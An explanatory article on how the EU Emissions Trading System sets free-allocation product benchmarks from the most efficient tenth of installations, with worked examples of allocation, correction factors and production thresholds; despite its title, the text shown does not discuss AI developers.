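# How the EU Emissions Trading System set product benchmarks from its top ten percent of installations, and what that implies for ranking AI developers by safety

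## What is the EU Emissions Trading System, and why does it give allowances away?

The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) is a market in permits to emit greenhouse gases. It opened in 2005 and covers power stations, energy-intensive industries such as steel, cement, glass, paper and chemicals, flights within Europe and, since 2024, shipping. EU governments created it to help meet their obligations under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for 37 industrialised countries. Phase 1 of the system (2005-2007) was a pilot, Phase 2 (2008-2012) coincided with the first Kyoto commitment period, Phase 3 ran from 2013 to 2020, and Phase 4 runs from 2021 to 2030. In Phase 3 the system covered about half of the EU's greenhouse gas emissions and, according to the European Commission's *EU ETS Handbook* (2017), more than 11,000 power stations and industrial plants in 31 countries.

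### The cap, the allowance and the yearly settlement

The system is a "cap and trade" scheme. The European Parliament and the Council (the body of national ministers) pass a law that caps total emissions for each year, and the authorities issue only that many allowances. *Directive 2003/87/EC* (2003) defined an allowance as the right to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, which one company may transfer to another. "Equivalent" means that other gases, such as nitrous oxide, count as the amount of carbon dioxide that would warm the climate as much.

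The cap for power stations and industrial plants was 2,084,301,856 allowances in 2013. It then fell by 38,264,246 a year, which is 1.74 percent of the average annual quantity for 2008-2012. Legislators have since raised the rate to 2.2 percent from 2021, 4.3 percent from 2024 and 4.4 percent from 2028. Each rate is applied to the same 2008-2012 average, so the cap falls by the same number of allowances each year until the rate changes.

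Every plant measures its emissions, an independent verifier checks the figure, and the operator then surrenders one allowance for each tonne emitted in the previous year. An operator who surrenders too few pays a fine of €100 per missing tonne, adjusted for inflation since 2013, and must still surrender the missing allowances, so paying the fine does not avoid the cap.

Trading shifts emissions cuts to the plants that can make them most cheaply. Suppose an allowance sells for €80, factory A can cut a tonne for €30, and factory B can only do it for €120. A makes the cut and sells its spare allowance to B. A is €50 better off and B has saved €40, while total emissions are the same as if B had made the cut itself. The Commission preferred trading to a uniform limit on every plant, which would have left companies little choice about where to cut. It also preferred trading to a carbon tax, which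 would not have guaranteed a particular level of emissions and would have needed every member state to agree on the right price.

Authorities either auction allowances, using sealed bids and charging all winners the same price, or give them to plants for free. Auctioning has been the default since 2013, and the directive reserves 57 percent of Phase 4 allowances for it. Auctions raised more than €258 billion from 2013 to 2025, according to *Free allocation in the EU emissions trading system*, a European Parliament briefing by López Hernández. Power companies now buy nearly all their allowances, but industrial companies don't. They received more than five billion free ones between 2013 and 2019, according to *The EU's Emissions Trading System* (2020), an audit of free allocation by the European Court of Auditors.

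### Allocation by past emissions, 2005-2012

In the first two phases, governments gave away almost all allowances. They could auction up to 5 percent in Phase 1 and 10 percent in Phase 2, but even in Phase 2 they auctioned only about 4 percent. Each government wrote a national allocation plan that listed its plants and how many allowances each would get, and the Commission approved the plan or amended the total. Most plans started from each plant's past emissions, a method known as grandfathering.

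This method was attractive because it disrupted businesses very little, but its defect is clear when two plants make the same product. For example, two glassworks might have equal output, but one emits 60,000 tonnes a year while the other, having already rebuilt its furnace, emits 40,000. Allocation by past emissions gives the first 60,000 allowances and the second 40,000, so the owner who paid for a new furnace receives a third fewer. The standard criticism, according to the Commission's handbook, is that the method favoured high emitters and ignored early action.

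Free allocation also weakens the incentive to cut emissions if companies expect the next round to be based on more recent emissions. A tonne cut today then saves a plant one allowance now but reduces its free allocation by one allowance in every year of the next period. At the extreme, the plant does better to delay cuts until after the reference years.

The surplus had a somewhat different origin. In Phase 1 no reliable emissions data existed, so governments worked largely from estimates, and the cap was simply the sum of their national plans. A strict government put its own industry at a disadvantage against a neighbour's, and the Commission found that differences between the plans distorted competition. In Phase 2 the 2008 recession cut production and emissions, but plants kept receiving the number of allowances that governments had already fixed. The auditors report that governments handed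 out more allowances than were needed in every year from 2005 to 2012. Companies kept the excess, the price collapsed, and many operators could meet their obligations entirely with free allowances left over from earlier years.

Auctioning the same number of allowances would have left just as many spare, so free allocation alone does not explain the surplus. The problem was that the cap was the sum of decisions about how generously to treat individual plants. Since Phase 3, the EU has set the cap centrally before deciding free allocation, which must fit within it. The existing surplus took longer to deal with. Since 2019, a Market Stability Reserve has withdrawn allowances from auctions when too many are in circulation. The Brussels Times reported in *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes* that about 190 million will go into the reserve in the twelve months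 from September 2026.

### Carbon leakage, the reason free allocation survived

Although auctioning is the default and free allocation started badly, the EU still gives many allowances away. The legal reason is to prevent carbon leakage, which is a rise in emissions elsewhere because production moves away from the EU carbon price. A cement company that has to pay for every tonne it emits in Spain might make its cement in a country without a carbon price and ship it to the EU. Spain would lose the jobs and the EU would record lower emissions, but global emissions would not fall, and they would rise if the foreign kiln were dirtier.

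Free allocation lowers the cost of staying in the EU. Power companies don't need this help, because they compete mostly with others on the same grid and can add the carbon cost to the price of electricity. A steelmaker that competes with importers is less able to do that. So the EU ended free allocation for electricity in 2013, except to help some poorer member states modernise their power plants. It kept free allocation for industry, with the largest share going to sectors officially listed as at risk of moving production abroad.

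It is hard to tell how large the risk of leakage was. The auditors cite a Commission-funded study that found no evidence of leakage, and other studies that attribute its absence to the free allowances. Sectors responsible for more than 90 percent of industrial emissions received all or most of their allowances free, which leaves only a small comparison group for testing that explanation.

The directive calls free allocation transitional, but some sectors on the list have no end date. For goods covered by the carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM), a carbon charge on imports that replaces free allocation in some sectors, the free allowances run out in 2034. The system is also open for renegotiation again. On 17 July 2026, the Commission published its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which would amend the 2003 directive.

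### Why a free allowance still has a price

A plant that receives free allowances still has a reason to cut its emissions, because it can sell any allowance it doesn't use. A free allowance is therefore worth as much as a bought one, and using it means giving up the money from selling it. Economists call that lost income an opportunity cost.

Suppose an allowance costs €80, close to the 2023 average auction price of €83.24 reported by ICAP, an international forum of governments with carbon markets. A plant emits 100,000 tonnes a year and could cut 10,000 tonnes at €60 each, or €600,000 in all. Here is the outcome for three such plants that differ only in how many allowances they get free.

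| Free allowances | Yearly carbon cost without the cut | Yearly carbon cost with the cut, including the €600,000 | Gain from cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €8.0 million | €7.8 million | €200,000 |
| 90,000 | €0.8 million | €0.6 million | €200,000 |
| 110,000 | income of €0.8 million | income of €1.0 million | €200,000 |

The last column is the same in every row. A plant with emissions *E* and free allowances *F* faces a carbon bill of *p* × (*E* − *F*), where *p* is the price of an allowance. Cutting *E* by one tonne lowers the bill by *p*, whatever *F* is, so free allocation makes the owner richer without changing the reward for cutting another tonne.

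The power companies of Phases 1 and 2 provide some support for this. They received their allowances free but still raised electricity prices to reflect what the allowances were worth, and so collected windfall profits. They plainly did not treat a free allowance as costless. But this is evidence about how they set prices, and a company can price its product correctly and still fail to make its boilers more efficient.

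The argument also requires that *F* not change when *E* changes. Grandfathering violates this condition whenever a plant's current emissions affect its future allocation. The method that replaced it in Phase 3 mostly fixes this problem. It multiplies a plant's production by a common number of allowances per tonne of product, which regulators derive from the average emissions of the ten percent most efficient installations. A plant's emissions therefore have little or no effect on its allocation.

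Since 2021, however, the authorities have adjusted a plant's free allowances when its production, averaged over two years, changes by 15 percent or more. If the plant with 90,000 free allowances makes 100,000 tonnes of product, it receives 0.9 allowances for each tonne. If it cuts emissions by 20,000 tonnes through better technology, it saves the full €1.6 million. If it makes the same cut by producing a fifth less, its free allocation eventually drops by 18,000 as well, and it saves only €160,000. The campaign group Sandbag argues in *Why Free Allocation in the EU ETS must stop urgently* that allocation in proportion to output does nothing for reuse, recycling or using less material. It cites a report in which recycling and material efficiency could supply half of the emission cuts in EU steel by 2050.

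This seems to be a consequence of the leakage policy, not an oversight. If a company could keep its free allowances after closing a plant, they would give it no reason to keep the plant open. Protection against leakage therefore has to depend on producing in Europe, and to that extent it must weaken the incentive to produce less.

A second doubt is about how companies behave. According to the Commission's handbook, free allocation in theory leaves the gain from cutting each tonne unchanged, but in practice it may make cutting less urgent, because the plant needs less cash to comply. In the table, the owner who gets nothing free has an €8 million bill every year, while the owner with 110,000 free allowances has a surplus. Both could earn the same €200,000 by cutting emissions, but the owner with the bill would probably look for that saving first. The auditors go further and state flatly that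 free allowances reduce the incentive. They didn't measure the effect, and they found that the Commission had not yet assessed whether free allocation had made plants more efficient. The disagreement is about how far real companies depart from the theory, which arithmetic can't settle.

### Two meanings of "reward"

Officials usually defend the current method by saying that it rewards efficient plants, and the word covers two quite different claims.

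Under benchmarking, a cleaner plant receives more free allowances relative to its needs than a dirtier one. Suppose two plants each make 100,000 tonnes of the same product and receive 90,000 free allowances. The cleaner one emits 85,000 tonnes, so it has 106 percent of what it needs and can sell the extra 5,000 allowances for €400,000. The dirtier one emits 120,000 tonnes, so it has 75 percent of what it needs and must buy the other 30,000 for €2.4 million. The European Commission describes this effect on its website when it says that plants that meet their benchmark will get all the allowances they need. Under grandfathering, both plants would have received about 100 percent of what they need.

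The other claim is that a plant has a stronger reason to become cleaner. The same two plants have an equal reason, because either would save €80 by cutting one more tonne. On the opportunity-cost argument, each would also have saved €80 under a one-off grant based on past emissions, or with no free allowances at all. A method can therefore give clean plants a large reward without giving any plant a stronger reason to cut emissions.

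The two may still be connected, but the connection has to be shown. The dirtier plant's €2.4 million bill might push its managers to act, if the Commission is right about cash and urgency, and ending the link between a plant's own emissions and its future allowances removes a reason to delay. Comparing each plant's free allowances with its verified emissions is enough to check the first claim, provided the records are good. Checking the second requires estimating what the same plants would have emitted under a different rule, which no records show.

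## How did the first benchmarks come out of the top ten percent?

Whether a clean plant gets all the allowances it needs depends on the benchmark value, the common number of allowances per tonne of product. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 27 April 2011 determining transitional Union-wide rules* (2011), usually cited as Decision 2011/278/EU, set the first EU-wide values, which applied throughout Phase 3. Britain already had benchmarks for new plants in Phase 2, and its Environment Agency looked into whether the same figures would suit existing plants.

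### What Article 10a required

In April 2009 the Parliament and the Council revised the emissions trading directive, and the new Article 10a set the terms for free allocation. The starting point for each benchmark was the "average performance of the 10 % most efficient installations" (regulated plants) in a sector in 2007 and 2008. The Commission had to calculate benchmarks for products rather than inputs such as fuel, consult the industries concerned, and finish before the trading period began. It also had to take account of the most efficient techniques available, including substitute products, biomass and carbon capture, and its rules could not encourage higher emissions.

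The article made the measured average of the top ten percent a "starting point," which left the Commission some room to write a different benchmark value into law.

Both reference years had ended before the article became law, so no company could change the result by running its plant differently. Companies could only influence which figures reached the Commission. Legislators gave the Commission only about twenty months, until 31 December 2010, and it missed that deadline by four months.

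### Choosing the products

A benchmark needs a product that officials can define and that enough plants make. The Commission couldn't set one for every product. In the chemical industry alone, companies had pre-registered 150,000 substances with the EU's chemicals agency in 2008. Ecofys, Fraunhofer ISI and Öko-Institut's *Methodology for the free allocation of emission allowances in the EU ETS* (2009), a consultants' study for the Commission, describes three options put forward by Cefic, the industry's European association. The most thorough would have given every chemical process its own benchmark, several hundred in all. The consultants dismissed it as unworkable and preferred to cover the products behind roughly 80 percent of the industry's emissions, leaving the rest to a general method.

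By Cefic's figures, eight product groups were enough to reach that line. They ranged from nitric acid, at 41 million tonnes a year, to carbon black, at 4.6 million, out of 190 million for the whole industry. The Commission set fifteen chemical benchmarks, partly because it split some of the groups and went a little further down the list.

Officials expected around 50 product benchmarks to cover about 75 percent of industrial emissions, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2011). They worked closely with the industries to choose products, based on volume of emissions, number of plants and how uniform each product was.

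### From a factory to a point on the curve

The Commission next needed each plant's emissions and output for 2007 and 2008. According to its *Update of benchmark values for the years 2021* (2021), European industry associations organised the collection, and participation was voluntary. Each association followed a "sector rule book", for which the Commission had issued guidance. Consultants then approached plants that the associations had missed, and national authorities also sent in data.

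When a factory makes several products, its total emissions don't show how much each product causes, so the emissions had to be divided among them. The part of a plant whose emissions belong to one benchmark is called a sub-installation. Its emissions include those from any heat used to make the product, even when a neighbouring plant supplies the heat. Otherwise, a paper mill that bought its steam would look cleaner than one that ran its own boiler. Emissions from generating electricity, and from heat that the plant sells, are subtracted from the total.

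Suppose a factory emits 75,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in a year, of which 10,000 come from generating electricity and 5,000 from heat it sells to the town. That leaves 60,000 tonnes for the product. If the factory made 100,000 tonnes of the product, the product's emission intensity is 0.60 tonnes per tonne. The benchmark curve ranks every sub-installation making the product from lowest intensity to highest.

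Counting only on-site emissions did not work for products that can be made with either fuel or electricity, such as mineral wool. An electric furnace releases almost nothing on site, so electric plants would have looked cleaner than they were. For these products, the Commission included the emissions from generating the electricity when it set the benchmark value. It then removed the electricity share when calculating a plant's free allowances, because the system gives none for electricity.

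Refineries posed a different problem because no two produce the same mix of fuels. The Commission therefore treated a refinery's whole output as a single product, the "CO2 weighted tonne". Each process unit is weighted by how much carbon dioxide it typically emits compared with basic crude distillation, and a refinery's output is the weighted sum of its units' throughput. A refinery with many energy-intensive units therefore counts as producing more, and the curve compares refineries on how efficiently they run the units they have.

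### The best tenth of twenty plants

With the curve in place, the European Commission took the arithmetic average of the best tenth of installations. For a product made at twenty plants, for example, that would be the average of the best two.

| Plants, cleanest first | Emission intensity (tonnes per tonne of product) |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.60, 0.80, 0.82, 0.84, 0.85 |
| 6 to 10 | 0.87, 0.88, 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 |
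| 11 to 15 | 0.96, 0.98, 1.00, 1.03, 1.06 |
| 16 to 20 | 1.10, 1.15, 1.20, 1.30, 1.50 |

Ten percent of twenty is two, so the top-ten-percent average is (0.60 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.70. The average of all twenty plants is 0.985.

Suppose the benchmark value is also 0.70, and each plant makes 100,000 tonnes and receives the full benchmark amount of 70,000 allowances. Plant 1 emits 60,000 tonnes and has 10,000 allowances to sell. Plant 2 is the second cleanest of twenty, which puts it in the best tenth, but it emits 80,000 tonnes and must buy 10,000 allowances, which costs €800,000 at €80 each.

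Unless every plant in the best tenth has the same emissions intensity, at least one has an intensity above the average. "Top ten percent" describes the plants that officials average. The share of plants that get all the free allowances they need can be much smaller, and here it is one in twenty.

The average is also more sensitive to any one plant's figure when the curve is short. If the best tenth contains *k* plants and the figure for one of them changes by *d*, the average changes by *d*/*k*. An error in one of those figures would shift the average by a twentieth of the error on a curve of 200 plants, but by half of it on this curve.

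A missing plant can matter even more. Suppose the owner of plant 1 never sends in its data, and the Commission averages the best two of the remaining nineteen. The benchmark becomes (0.80 + 0.82) / 2 = 0.81, which is 16 percent higher, and every plant receives 0.11 more allowances per tonne. Across all twenty plants, that makes 220,000 extra allowances a year, worth €17.6 million. If plant 20's data is missing instead, the best two are the same and the benchmark doesn't change.

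Plant size makes no difference either, because the average is unweighted. If plant 1 made only 20,000 tonnes and plant 2 made 180,000, an average weighted by production would be 0.78, but the Commission's method would still give 0.70. A small plant with an unusual advantage therefore counts as much as a large one.

Real curves can be this short. In the 2016-2017 data, the European Commission counted 24 sub-installations for sintered ore (iron ore baked into lumps for the blast furnace), 28 for hot metal (the liquid iron the furnace produces) and 33 for coke. The best tenth of each is two or three plants. For refineries, which have 90 sub-installations, it is about nine.

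Once it had the averages, the European Commission had to check whether they reflected the most efficient techniques, as Article 10a required, and it commissioned a study of what plants in Europe and abroad could achieve. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open the Decision, do not name any product whose value changed because of this check. The Commission's 2021 account describes the values taken from curves simply as the average of the ten percent most efficient installations. The check seems to have changed few of the averages, if any.

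### Where the 54 values came from

There were 54 benchmarks, 52 for products and two general ones for heat and fuel, but only some went through the whole procedure. The European Commission gives this breakdown.

| Origin of the value | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark curve, all kinds of plant | 29 | most products |
| Benchmark curve, single-product plants only | 14 | lime, bricks, glass bottles, tissue paper |
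| Technical literature | 7 | hot metal, coke, newsprint, heat, fuel |
| Another benchmark | 4 | hydrogen, synthesis gas, aromatics, coated fine paper |

The single-product group exists because some factories could not divide their emissions between products. A mill that makes tissue and office paper with steam from one boiler may have no record of how much steam each product used. For these products, the European Commission left such plants off the curve but still used the resulting value to allocate allowances to them. The Decision lists twelve such products, and the later account lists fourteen. Specialised plants may be cleaner or dirtier than mixed ones, so the direction of any bias is unclear. As a precaution, the Commission compared the averages with published figures on efficient techniques.

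Seven benchmark values were not based on a curve. The steel industry's data on coke and hot metal lacked information on waste gases, exported heat and electricity, so officials took the energy flows of an efficient plant from the EU's reference documents on best available techniques and converted them into emissions with standard factors. The values for newsprint and two kinds of pulp also came from the literature.

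Seven of the 54 benchmarks were first set from engineers' estimates of what the best tenth of installations would probably achieve, and these seven include some of the biggest. Hot metal accounted for about 110 million free allowances in 2021, more than any other benchmark, and heat for about 80 million. Going by that year's preliminary figures, the seven together accounted for more than two-fifths of free allocation.

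The heat and fuel benchmarks are fallbacks for production that has no product benchmark. The Commission based both on natural gas, which releases 56.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per terajoule of energy. The fuel benchmark uses that figure directly. The heat benchmark also assumes that a boiler is 90 percent efficient, which gives 56.1 / 0.9 = 62.3 tonnes per terajoule of heat delivered. District heating companies and others had objected to an assumption of 93 percent, which would have given 60.3 tonnes. Using 90 percent instead gave everyone who relied on the heat benchmark about 3 percent more allowances.

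The four borrowed values put competitors on equal terms. Refineries and chemical plants both make hydrogen, for example, so the Commission derived the hydrogen value from the refinery benchmark. Coated fine paper has the same value as uncoated, 0.318 allowances per tonne.

### One product, one benchmark

All plants making a product share one benchmark value, regardless of their fuel, raw material, technology or country. The European Commission said it did not want to distort the advantage of plants that make the product with less carbon. Most of the companies and groups it consulted accepted this principle. The Commission reported that the sugar industry and a few member states that burn a lot of coal did not accept it and asked for more free allowances for coal-fired plants.

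Coal typically releases about 95 tonnes of CO2 per terajoule burned. A factory that burns it in a boiler that is 90 percent efficient therefore emits 105.6 tonnes for each terajoule of heat. The heat benchmark is 62.3 tonnes, so free allowances at that rate would leave 41 percent of the factory's emissions uncovered, even if its boiler is as efficient as a gas boiler.

Poland asked the General Court, which hears challenges to Commission decisions, to annul the Decision. BBC News' *EU court rebuffs Poland over CO2 emissions* noted that Poland generated about 90 percent of its electricity from coal. Power stations get almost no free allowances for electricity, though, so the dispute was mainly about factories and heating plants. According to Climate Case Chart's *Republic of Poland v European Commission* (T-370/11), Poland argued that the Commission had ignored each country's particular fuels,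 breached equal treatment, imposed a disproportionate burden and exceeded its powers. The court rejected all four arguments on 7 March 2013.

The court held that Poland could not use the treaty's rules on energy policy to challenge the Decision's treatment of fuels, because the Decision carried out a directive based on the EU's environmental powers. The principle of equal treatment in EU law can forbid treating different situations alike, and the judges accepted that coal and gas plants are in different situations. But they found the uniform treatment justified. The General Court of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *La décision de la Commission concernant l'allocation des quotas d'émission* (2013), gives the reasons. Separate benchmarks for each fuel would not encourage coal users to look for ways of cutting emissions, and they might lead gas users to switch to coal.

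The boiler example supports most of this. If coal had its own heat benchmark of 105.6, a factory that switched to gas would emit 43.3 tonnes less per terajoule but lose 43.3 free allowances once its allocation caught up, so the switch would not lower its carbon costs. Under the common benchmark, it keeps its 62.3 allowances and saves about €3,460 per terajoule at an allowance price of €80. A gas user who moved to coal under separate benchmarks would face no extra carbon cost, which is the court's second worry. The court's first point is a little too broad, because a coal plant with its own benchmark could still profit from a better boiler. Burning less coal would not change its benchmark.

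Poland also argued that the system would hurt the competitiveness of countries that depend on coal. The judges replied that the rules would be phased in from 2013, that the EU had created support for poorer member states, and that governments could help industries at risk of carbon leakage. They did not deny that coal plants would pay more, and thought this was consistent with the principle that the polluter pays.

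The court applied a lenient test. The judges wrote, as quoted by Courthouse News, that Poland had not shown the benchmarks to be "manifestly inappropriate" for their objectives. That leaves open whether another design would have been better.

The benchmarks are also neutral between technologies only within a product, and a plant's technology can affect which product it is counted as making. The Commission's rule was that direct substitutes should share a benchmark, but someone had to decide what counted as a substitute. Colourless glass bottles have a benchmark of 0.382 allowances per tonne and coloured ones 0.306. Grey cement clinker, the main ingredient of ordinary cement, has 0.766 and white clinker 0.987. The gap is much wider in steel, where hot metal from a blast furnace has 1.328 and ordinary steel from an electric arc furnace has 0.283.

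### Who supplied the figures, and who checked them

The companies that supplied the data had a direct financial interest in a high benchmark for their own product. In the twenty-plant example, a higher average gives every plant more allowances, including plant 1, whose own low figure had held the average down. Companies in other industries had only a weak reason to object to a high benchmark. Free allocation has an overall ceiling, and if the total exceeds it, everyone takes the same percentage cut.

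Industry lobbied openly while the benchmarks were being set. BusinessEurope (2010), the employers' federation, warned that overly strict benchmarks would cause the leakage that free allocation was meant to prevent. The European Commission held five meetings of about 100 participants each and about 100 private meetings with individual groups. Steelmakers wanted free allowances for all their waste gases, including gas burnt for electricity, but the Commission granted only part of that. Their association, Eurofer, then sued over the steel benchmarks. The General Court declared the case inadmissible, as Steel Times International's *Benchmarks under the ETS to be judged at a national level* reported, so the court did not rule on whether the values were right.

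None of this is evidence that an association left out clean plants or skewed its data. It also made sense to involve the associations, because they knew the processes and already had contact with the plants. But a voluntary collection run by the beneficiaries needs strong checks, particularly at the clean end of a curve with few plants, where one missing plant can change the result.

The European Commission and its consultants checked whether the rule books followed the guidance and whether the averages were plausible. Approaching plants outside the associations' data was probably the most useful safeguard, because it directly addressed the risk of missing plants. The Decision says only that independent verifiers examined the plant data "to the extent necessary", and does not give the share of plants they examined or what they found.

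The same Decision set much stricter rules for the production figures that plants later submitted to claim their allowances. National authorities could accept only data that an independent verifier had found, with a high level of assurance, to be free of significant misstatement. Where records were incomplete, the operator had to fill the gap with an estimate of no more than 90 percent of what the available data implied. An error in one of these figures would have affected one plant's allowances, while an error at the clean end of a curve would have affected every plant making the product. For the next revision, the Commission used verified reports from operators and examined around 300 plants in detail.

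## How many free allowances did a plant then receive?

To work out how many free allowances a plant gets, national authorities multiply the benchmark value by three other numbers:

*F* = *B* × *H* × *L* × *C*

*F* is the plant's free allocation for the year and *B* is the benchmark value. *H* is the historical activity level, the plant's production in a set of past years. The leakage factor *L* is 1 for sectors on the carbon leakage list and lower for the rest. *C* is the correction factor, a uniform cut that the Commission applies when total free allocation would exceed its ceiling.

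If a plant has several sub-installations, the authorities multiply *B*, *H* and *L* for each one, add up the results and apply *C* to the total. Under the heat and fuel benchmarks, *H* is the energy the plant used, in terajoules. Some emissions fit no benchmark, such as the carbon dioxide from certain chemical reactions. For these, a plant receives allowances equal to 97 percent of its own past emissions, falling to 91 percent in 2028, so the new method keeps a little of the old grandfathering.

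### Which past years count

For Phase 3, the European Commission told authorities to use a plant's median yearly production in 2005-2008, or its median in 2009-2010 if that was higher. Suppose a cement works made 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.7 million tonnes in 2005-2008, then 0.6 and 0.7 million in 2009-2010. The medians are 0.95 and 0.65 million, so the authorities would have used 0.95 million. Authorities kept each plant's figure until 2020 unless the plant closed, cut production drastically or changed its capacity.

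Phase 4 uses a 2014-2018 baseline for allocation in 2021-2025 and a 2019-2023 baseline for 2026-2030. For the first period, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/331* (2019) replaced the median with the average. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/873* (2024) restored the median for the second period, to reduce the effect of special circumstances such as economic crises. If a plant made 1.0, 0.6, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.85 million tonnes in 2019-2023, its average is 0.86 million but its median is 0.9 million, so using the median makes one very bad year reduce its allocation less.

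New plants have no past production, so in Phase 3 the authorities multiplied a new plant's capacity by a standard rate of use for its product. They now use the plant's output in its first full calendar year instead.

The leakage factor for sectors not on the carbon leakage list fell from 0.8 in 2013 to 0.3 in 2020, and it will reach zero in 2030 for everything except district heating. Since 2026, a separate CBAM factor, which started at 97.5 percent, has also reduced the allocation for goods covered by the border charge.

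### The correction factor

In Phase 3, the Commission added up the free allowances all plants could claim and compared the total with a ceiling, roughly industry's share of the EU-wide cap. The total exceeded the ceiling, so the Commission cut every plant's allocation by the same percentage. López Hernández reports that plants received 94.27 percent of the calculated amount in 2013 and 78.01 percent in 2020. The average cut over the eight years was close to 14 percent.

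The Commission also calculated the cut in a way that made it slightly deeper than the ceiling required. It counted every sector's allocation as if the leakage factor were 1, although plants not on the list would receive much less. The effect was probably small, because the listed sectors produced most industrial emissions. For Phase 4 the Commission applies the leakage factors before it compares the total with the ceiling.

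The factor fell every year because the ceiling shrank with the cap, while the claims were based on fixed past production and did not shrink. The cap dropped by about 12.9 percent between 2013 and 2020. That decline alone would have lowered the factor from 94.27 percent to about 82 percent.

The other four points or so seem to come from a lawsuit. Exxon Mobil, Dow Chemical, Shell and others had challenged the Commission's decision to reduce their free allowances. EUobserver reported that on 28 April 2016 the European Court of Justice ruled that the companies had received too many. The Commission lowered the factor in 2017 as a result.

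For 2021-2025 the Commission set the correction factor at 100 percent, so there was no cut. The ceiling now follows from the rule that governments auction 57 percent of allowances, but the Commission can draw on a buffer of 3 percent of all allowances before it cuts anyone's allocation, including in 2026-2030. Energy-intensive industries still asked in February 2026 for measures to keep the correction factor from applying again.

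### Two cement works

Grey cement clinker had a Phase 3 benchmark of 0.766 allowances per tonne and a leakage factor of 1. A plant with a historical activity level of one million tonnes therefore received, in 2013:

0.766 × 1,000,000 × 1 × 0.9427 ≈ 722,000 allowances

Suppose two plants both have that historical level and still make a million tonnes of clinker a year. Plant A emits 0.75 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of clinker, and plant B emits 0.85.

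| | Free allowances for each plant | Plant A (emits 750,000 tonnes) | Plant B (emits 850,000 tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a correction factor | 766,000 | sells 16,000 | buys 84,000 |
| 2013 factor | 722,000 | buys 28,000 | buys 128,000 |
| 2020 factor | 598,000 | buys 152,000 | buys 252,000 |

Plant A beats the benchmark and still has to buy allowances in both years. To get everything it needed for free in 2020, it would have had to emit less than 0.598 tonnes per tonne, 22 percent below the benchmark. The Commission stated that plants meeting their benchmark get all the allowances they need. This was therefore wrong, in every year of Phase 3, for any plant that emitted exactly at its benchmark and kept production at its historical level.

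The correction took the same number of free allowances from each plant, so plant A kept its advantage from being cleaner and needs 100,000 fewer allowances than plant B in every row. But the correction also meant that a plant that would have had allowances to sell had to buy some instead.

Legislators addressed this problem in the 2023 revision of the directive by exempting the best performers from any future correction. López Hernández describes them as the 10 percent most efficient installations, but the test in the 2024 regulation is narrower. A sub-installation qualifies only if its emission intensity is below the average of the best tenth, measured in 2021-2022. On the earlier curve of twenty plants, where that average was 0.70, plant 1 would qualify at 0.60. Plant 2, at 0.80, would not, even though it belongs to the best tenth.

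The exemption then covers the whole plant, but only if the sub-installations that pass account for more than 60 percent of its allocation before correction. If an efficient kiln accounts for 70 percent, the whole plant is exempt from the cut, including an inefficient boiler, whereas at 55 percent none of it is. The Commission has to allow for the exempt plants when it calculates the factor, so all the others would take a slightly deeper cut.

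Most plants have to buy some allowances even when the factor is 100 percent. The Brussels Times' *EU emissions trading benchmark overhaul may shield industry from cost surge* reported in May 2026 that, under the values then proposed for 2026-2030, free allowances would cover about 75 percent of industry's emissions on average. Spain has since approved its final allocation, under which more than 650 plants will share an average of 38.1 million free allowances a year, according to The Corner's *Spain allocates 38.1 million annual free emission allowances to industry*. The article also reports that the share of these plants' emissions not covered by free allowances will rise from 20.0 percent in 2025 to 21.3 percent in 2026.

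### When production rises or falls

The table assumes that both plants still produce as much as they did in the baseline years. A change in output can matter more than efficiency. If plant B had made only 800,000 tonnes of clinker in 2013, it would have emitted 680,000 tonnes of CO2 but still received 722,000 allowances, so it could have sold 42,000. The cleaner plant A, working at full output, would have had to buy 28,000.

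Phase 3 rules reduced a plant's free allowances for lower production only when yearly production fell by at least half in a sub-installation that supplied at least 30 percent of those allowances, or more than 50,000 of them. From the next year, the sub-installation received half its allowances if production had fallen by 50 to 75 percent, a quarter if it had fallen by 75 to 90 percent, and none if it had fallen further. It received the full amount again once production rose above half of the historical level.

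Steps like these give a plant a strong reason to keep a half-idle kiln running just above the threshold. At 2013 rates, a plant with a historical level of one million tonnes of clinker kept all 722,000 allowances if it made 510,000 tonnes, but only 361,000 if it made 500,000. The extra 10,000 tonnes brought it another 361,000 allowances, worth about €29 million at €80 each.

There was no matching rule for growth, so a plant that produced more with its existing kiln received no extra allowances. To receive more, it had to make a physical change to its equipment, usually one that added at least 10 percent to its capacity.

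Since 2021, a 15 percent rise or fall in a plant's two-year average production has been enough to change its allocation. The next table shows the share of its original allocation that a plant would get under each set of rules if its production stayed at the level shown and its capacity did not change.

| Production, as a share of the historical level | Allocation in Phase 3 | Allocation in Phase 4 |
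|---|---|---|
| 120 percent | 100 percent | 120 percent |
| 90 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| 80 percent | 100 percent | 80 percent |
| 51 percent | 100 percent | 51 percent |
| 30 percent | 50 percent | 30 percent |
| 20 percent | 25 percent | 20 percent |
| 5 percent | none | 5 percent |

The two-year average keeps a single poor year from triggering a change. If a plant produces 100 percent of its historical level one year and 75 percent the next, the average is 87.5 percent and the plant keeps its full allocation. A second year at 75 percent lowers the average to 75 percent, and the allocation falls with it.

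A plant still loses allowances abruptly when its activity falls more than 15 percent below its historical level, but the drop is much smaller. A plant that falls from 86 to 84 percent loses about a sixth of its allowances, whereas one that fell below 50 percent in Phase 3 lost half. The Commission has also tightened the rule for closures. In Phase 3, a plant that shut in March kept that year's allowances, but now its entitlement ends on the day it closes.

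### How a plant can lose a fifth of its allowances

Until recently, a plant's allocation did not depend on whether its owner was doing anything to cut emissions. The 2023 revision of the directive added two conditions, and a plant that fails one or both can lose 20 percent of its free allowances for 2026-2030.

EU law requires many companies to have their energy use audited or to run a certified energy management system. One condition is that the plant must show it has carried out all the resulting recommendations, and an independent verifier must confirm this.

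An owner can skip a recommendation that would take more than three years to pay for itself, or that costs more than 5 percent of the plant's annual turnover or 25 percent of its profit. The owner can also take other measures that cut emissions by as much, or decline a recommendation that costs more than half the value of the allowances the plant would lose in a year as a penalty. For example, a plant due 700,000 allowances would lose 140,000 a year, worth €11.2 million at €80 each, so its owner can decline any recommendation that costs more than €5.6 million.

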